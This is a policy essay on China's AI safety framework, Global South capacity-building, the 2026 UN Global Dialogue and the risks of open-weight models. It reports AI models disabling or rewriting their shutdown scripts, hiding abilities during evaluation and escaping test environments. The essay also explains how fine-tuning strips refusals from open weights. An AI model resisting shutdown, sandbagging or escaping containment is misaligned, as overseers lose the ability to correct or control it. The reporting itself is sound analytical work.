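TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) links the framework series directly to China's diplomacy by describing it as a way of carrying out Xi's 2023 Initiative. The new version is based on the same principle of AI "for the positive and for good", so in domestic policy, officials do connect that slogan with severe risk.

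The framework discusses catastrophic risk more candidly than China's diplomats do. Its preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and may develop faster than people can predict or control. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities during evaluation, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems. It also proposes research on shared norms for catastrophic risk, but calls innovation the "first priority" in the same paragraph. Wen says companies do not have to follow the framework. Regulators may still use it as a benchmark when they supervise products.

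Official testing is moving in the same direction, though unevenly. China's first national standards on AI security, completed in 2025, still dealt with current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, but a benchmark does not stop a model's release. In November officials were still preparing standards to cover AI from development to deployment, with no timetable, according to AiSeek's news digest *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026).

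China's nearest thing to a new state control over open-weight models is a trade measure. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and agents. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the controls would cover transferring a model or running it on servers abroad, but not using it online. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them overseas. The government could use the controls to hold back a dangerous model or to keep valuable technology at home, as TC260 complains other countries do. Either way, a developing country could find it easier to rent a Chinese model over the internet than to run its own copy.

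The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). The count is somewhat harsh, since it includes years when models could do much less and presumably many minor releases. Developers may also have tested models privately, but a buyer in Nairobi can't see those results.

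DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026 with a 12-page risk policy. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will now approve online service and open-weight release separately. Before releasing weights, it will compare the model with the strongest one already available to download and with leading closed models. DeepSeek presumably reasons that a release adds little danger if an equally capable model is already available. But the standard could loosen whenever a competitor releases a more powerful model, and DeepSeek can change the policy because it is the company's own.

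China set up the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent it on these questions. Its Chinese name, 研究网络, means "research network", which better describes a group that links existing institutes. At the 2025 conference, it hosted a session where Chinese institutes launched voluntary safety commitments for companies, including one on frontier risks, according to IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). The organisers promised to follow up with disclosure and testing, but SemiAnalysis's figures suggest that disclosure, at least, has been slow.

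### Why so little of this reaches the Global South

China's capacity-building plans include safety, usually as the last item or one of several. The most concrete proposal is in point 12 of the 2025 Action Plan, where China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs suggests "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results. This would save a small ministry time and money, but a ministry that relied only on Chinese certificates would not learn to do its own testing.

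WAICO's role is unclear. According to the Jiemian text, it aims to help Global South countries build capacity in "innovation, application and governance". Governance could include testing models for dangerous abilities, but the text does not mention such testing. TC260 wants WAICO to be a platform for international cooperation on safety. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a 2025 analysis, predicted that WAICO would replace the Association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. If so, it will need evaluators as well as diplomats. The training courses may teach some risk evaluation. China has publicised the number of places on them but not what participants learn to test.

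Nobody in the Chinese government has explained the gap, but several causes are likely. The foreign ministry and the planning agency run the aid, while the internet regulator and technical institutes handle safety. Officials seem to treat severe risk as a matter for talks with Washington. Some of the tests are also less than a year old. Finally, TC260 warns that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot repair every copy, which is commercially awkward to publicize while promoting those models.

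Experts close to Chinese institutions have noticed the omission. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), by a Fudan University team led by Yao, recommends that cooperation with poorer countries go beyond short courses and include safety evaluation tools. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts that does not represent any government, goes further than any of China's diplomatic texts. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds fixed in advance, and a way to shut systems down. It also recommends that more countries have the tools and methods for these tests.

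A recent test of a DeepSeek model shows why that matters to a country using Chinese AI. About a week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia AI reported that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*. A ministry that runs downloaded open weights on its own machines does not get those filters. Its staff would have to build their own and know how to repeat the test.

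## Should closing the AI divide come before managing catastrophic risk?

Governments rarely have to postpone closing the AI divide to manage catastrophic risk, or the reverse, because the work falls mostly to different people. Donors and ministries build capacity, while limits on frontier development would bind a few companies, most of them in two countries. The two aims do conflict over open-weight models, which are useful to poorer countries but very hard to make safe.

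Delegations from 163 countries discussed both aims in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Some put access first, others put safety first, and a third group argued that countries cannot manage risk without capacity.

### Exclusion as the harm already happening

The Group of 77 (2026), the UN's main coalition of developing countries, told the Dialogue in a joint statement with China that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue". The Group wants capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation and to go beyond "isolated training activities". Although China joined the statement, much of what it has delivered so far fits that phrase.

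The inequality is easy to document. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that 27% of working-age people in the Global North use AI, compared with 15% in the South, and that the gap is growing. Uganda's minister said Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. Both statements come from the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a machine transcript of the second afternoon. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene* records the opening session, where Guterres said private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year. He called public spending on AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison.

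People who put access first also worry about who writes the rules. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. If those seven countries set demanding standards for testing and documentation, a large American company can hire a compliance department, but a start-up in Lilongwe probably can't. Malawi's minister said his country lacks scale but is expected to meet the same high standards, so it must "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind". Indonesia's minister summarized the argument as "capacity before compliance".

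China sells AI products, and its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, made a more commercial version of the argument. He said that digital sovereignty includes the right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks* (2026).

There is strong evidence that the Global South is being excluded from AI, but much less that safety rules are the cause. Access to capital, chips and energy concentrated computing power while frontier companies faced few binding safety rules. American chip controls do restrict access, though Washington justifies them mainly on national security grounds. The fear that safety rules will lock in the divide is therefore mostly about future rules. It is a good reason to exempt small developers or help them comply, but not to exempt the largest laboratories.

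*Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil-society coalition, points towards a similar division of duties. The Forum wants AI governance to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate diplomacy under which all countries share a duty but those that are richest and most responsible for the problem do more. Applied to frontier safety, the principle would put the heaviest obligations on the United States and China.

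### Limits that cannot wait

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued for early limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside frontier laboratories, and let governments block risky training. A company with a much stronger model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

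The waiting period is a response to AI that speeds up AI research. Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, said in Geneva that companies are giving their systems more autonomy to develop better ones, and that this autonomy makes the systems harder to control. In the worst case, people lose control altogether. Commercial and geopolitical competition keeps companies from slowing down on their own, so he wants international pressure for a safe pace.

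The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN-created group of 40 experts, presented its preliminary report at the Dialogue. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. If that continues, those tasks will be 2.7 to 5.7 times as large by the next meeting, in New York in May 2027, ten months after the one in Geneva. The Next Web (2026) reports that the panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments want clear evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act.

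People who put safety first give more weight to whether a harm can be reversed than to any comparison of today's harms. A country can still build a data centre five years late, but it could not undo a loss of control over AI or an engineered pandemic. Staying out of the AI race would not protect it either. Tallinn said that countries with no say in frontier development are exposed to its risks like everyone else.

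The argument for putting catastrophic risk first is weakest on probability, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely such a catastrophe is, and a large enough imagined harm can justify almost any precaution. Delaying development also does irreversible harm to some people, such as a patient who dies because a clinic has no one to read a scan. Amodei's limits would not close that clinic's AI service, which would make the choice very hard. They would apply to a handful of laboratories and have little effect on Malawi's health ministry, except perhaps some delay in getting the newest models.

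But Amodei's plan has a legitimacy problem. Lawmakers in the countries with frontier laboratories would have to pass it, and most of the people it is meant to protect can't vote there. Amodei also runs Anthropic, one of the companies it would regulate. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules to suit itself. The limits would apply to Anthropic too, but large companies generally find it easier than smaller rivals to comply with new rules.

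### Capacity as a condition of safety

Tallinn argued that closing the divide and governing the risks are one agenda, because most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI. Urvashi Aneja, who directs Digital Futures Lab, a research studio in Goa, made a similar argument. "One of the least-discussed AI divides is the lack of oversight capacity," she said, as quoted by eTrade for all.

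Language testing shows how the two aims could support each other. A laboratory may test in English and Chinese, but not in Chichewa, whether its model refuses to help with a weapon. A regulator in Malawi with trained staff could find and report any failures in Chichewa, which would help everyone who uses the model. Countries need common terms and methods to use each other's reports. In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that this would include comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and evaluation in several languages.

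The argument works only if donors pay for that kind of capacity. A UNESCO official told the Dialogue that the UN's inventory of its own AI work contains 508 tools and 498 research products, but only 152 entries for training and reporting of outcomes combined. Most programmes on offer would help a country use AI long before they helped it judge whether a frontier model is safe.

Building capacity also takes time. Germany, one of the world's richest countries, told the Dialogue that it will establish a national institute to evaluate advanced AI. If Germany is still at the planning stage, Malawi will not have its own evaluators until several more generations of frontier models have appeared. Even then, a Malawian regulator that found a dangerous flaw could warn the country's hospitals but could not make a company in California or Hangzhou withdraw the model. The wait is a good reason to fund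 evaluators now, but it does not justify delaying limits on frontier models until those evaluators are ready.

Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, criticise the UN for assuming that more access to AI is desirable and for placing opportunities and access ahead of safety and human rights on the agenda. They ask who gains from spreading a "brittle and risky technology". On that view, "capacity" should include a ministry's ability to reject some AI systems.

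### What the consultations measured

In the written consultations, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The question was much looser than a choice between the two aims, so the responses are not a vote on which matters more.

The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission from a civil-society coalition, shows the form. Respondents could choose up to four of seven themes as their "priorities for urgent action and active engagement". A ministry could therefore tick both capacity-building and safety, and many may have done so. Both IT-Online and Tanner and colleagues report the order of the themes without percentages, so the size of any lead is unclear. The safety option was "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", and no option mentioned catastrophic risk.

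The results suggest that the main split was between governments and everyone else. More than half of the written input came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more submissions than any other group, according to Aneja and Gupta. The groups that put safety first are therefore unlikely to have spoken only for the West. Governments also have a particular reason to favour capacity-building, since ministries would receive most of the money.

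The Global South Alliance chose safety, social and economic effects, compatible rules and human rights as its four priorities. It did not choose capacity-building, although it supports financing for it elsewhere in its submission. It also asked for "AI red lines", meaning uses that governments should prohibit, and for moratoria on systems that pose unacceptable risks. It was concerned that companies would test experimental AI in countries without regulations.

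These red lines were mainly about human rights. The Alliance wanted the Dialogue to move beyond a narrow focus on "AI safety" and criticised governance shaped by "hypothetical future risks". But after the meeting it joined four other coalitions in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which proposes a longer list of red lines that includes AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, alongside mass biometric surveillance and social scoring. The coalitions also want AI development to start from precaution, a position close to Amodei's reasoning, though they base it on human rights law.

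Developing countries' governments differed among themselves too, as their speeches in Geneva show:

| Speaker | Main request | On risk |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Bridging the AI divide, with technology partnerships and access to computing | Human oversight, but capacity before compliance |
| Malawi | Investment in energy, computing power and skills | Fears having to accept unacceptable risks |
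| Pakistan | A voice in writing the rules, open-source models and shared computing | Humans must keep command and legal responsibility |
| Namibia | Digital infrastructure, and later more trained regulators | Open models "without compromising safety" |
| Bahrain | Cooperation and compatible rules | Leading exploratory work on a global treaty on AI-related risks |

Several of these governments are asking for safety and access together. Bahrain's treaty work is at a very early stage but is more ambitious than anything the United States proposed at the meeting.

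### The American position

The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke mainly about adoption. She said that AI's benefits depend on widespread use, and that governments should set an example and build public trust. On security, she called voluntary cooperation between government and industry the only approach "agile enough to meet challenges as they arise". She also offered partner countries the "full AI stack", a package of American chips, models and services.

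Federal policy matches the speech. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the scheme is voluntary and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Aneja and Gupta criticise the United States for staying out of the Dialogue or playing only a marginal part in it. Strickland did speak, but she offered no binding limit on American companies.

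In Geneva, the United States and China were both promoting the spread of their own technology. Amodei's proposals conflict with both current American policy and China's reluctance to accept limits. The European Union has gone further by passing binding rules, but this summer it postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Some developing countries deal with both the United States and China. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July.

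The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises four areas of agreement identified by the Dialogue's co-chairs: AI's promise for development, the need to close divides, human rights and child protection, and international cooperation. These also omit limits on frontier models, although Guterres had asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" in his opening speech. Chatham House thinks the UN process cannot bind the United States or China anyway, and will do more good by helping other countries make their rules compatible.

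### When the model is open

Suppose Malawi's health ministry wants an assistant that answers nurses' questions in Chichewa. If it uses a closed model, it sends each question to a company's servers, pays for the answers, and depends on the company to improve the model's Chichewa. With an open-weight model, its engineers can download the parameters, train the model further on Chichewa text and local treatment guidelines, and run it on a computer in Lilongwe. Patients' data can stay in the country, and the supplier cannot switch the model off. The ministry still needs power, computers and skilled staff, which Malawi's minister asked for in Geneva.

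Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its parameters, and anyone with the model's file, including an attacker, can adjust them again. Training the model on examples in which it complies can weaken or remove the refusals. Since the attacker runs the model privately, the developer sees no suspicious requests and has no account to suspend.

Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it. When a company finds a flaw in a closed model, it changes the version on its servers and every user gets the correction. With an open-weight model, it can only publish a new file and ask people to switch. Old copies keep working on machines the company doesn't know about, and attackers have good reason to keep them.

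The danger grows with the model's abilities, and the best open models are now close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Defenders therefore have perhaps three to seven months after a dangerous skill appears in a publicly available closed model before it appears in an open one, which nobody can monitor.

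Kimi's lag is also about as long as the wait Amodei proposes. If American companies waited alone, Chinese ones could use the time to catch up, so a lasting limit probably needs both countries to take part. The leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so their lead is somewhat longer than Raschka's figure suggests.

Criminals already use open models. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, so keeping weights private would not have stopped all of them. The Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

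This is evidence of serious misuse but not yet of catastrophe, and it strengthens the case for capacity-building. A hospital that installs updates and keeps backups is safer whichever model an attacker uses, and poor countries have fewer people to do that work. Biological attacks would be harder to defend against, because vaccines take far longer to produce than software updates. Smith expects that risk to grow "in future years". If he is right, governments will have to consider withholding some models before anyone has misused them.

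Concordia AI's shutdown test of a DeepSeek model showed that safeguards in Chinese models do not yet remove the risk. According to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026), the chair's statement at the Shanghai conference backed both open-source development and stronger safeguards for frontier models. Since then, China's proposed export controls and DeepSeek's separate review of open releases have each created a way to hold a model back.

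If either step keeps a powerful model off the internet, the health ministry will be affected before any attacker is caught. But it rarely needs the newest model. It can adapt an older one whose weights are already public and rent access to a stronger one for difficult tasks, under a contract that protects patients' data. A delay of some months would matter little to a programme that takes years to build, but a permanent ban on open release above a certain level would matter much more because it would leave the ministry dependent on foreign suppliers for the best models, the lock-in that developing countries fear. At present, Chinese and American companies and their governments decide whether to release such models openly, without Malawi's involvement.
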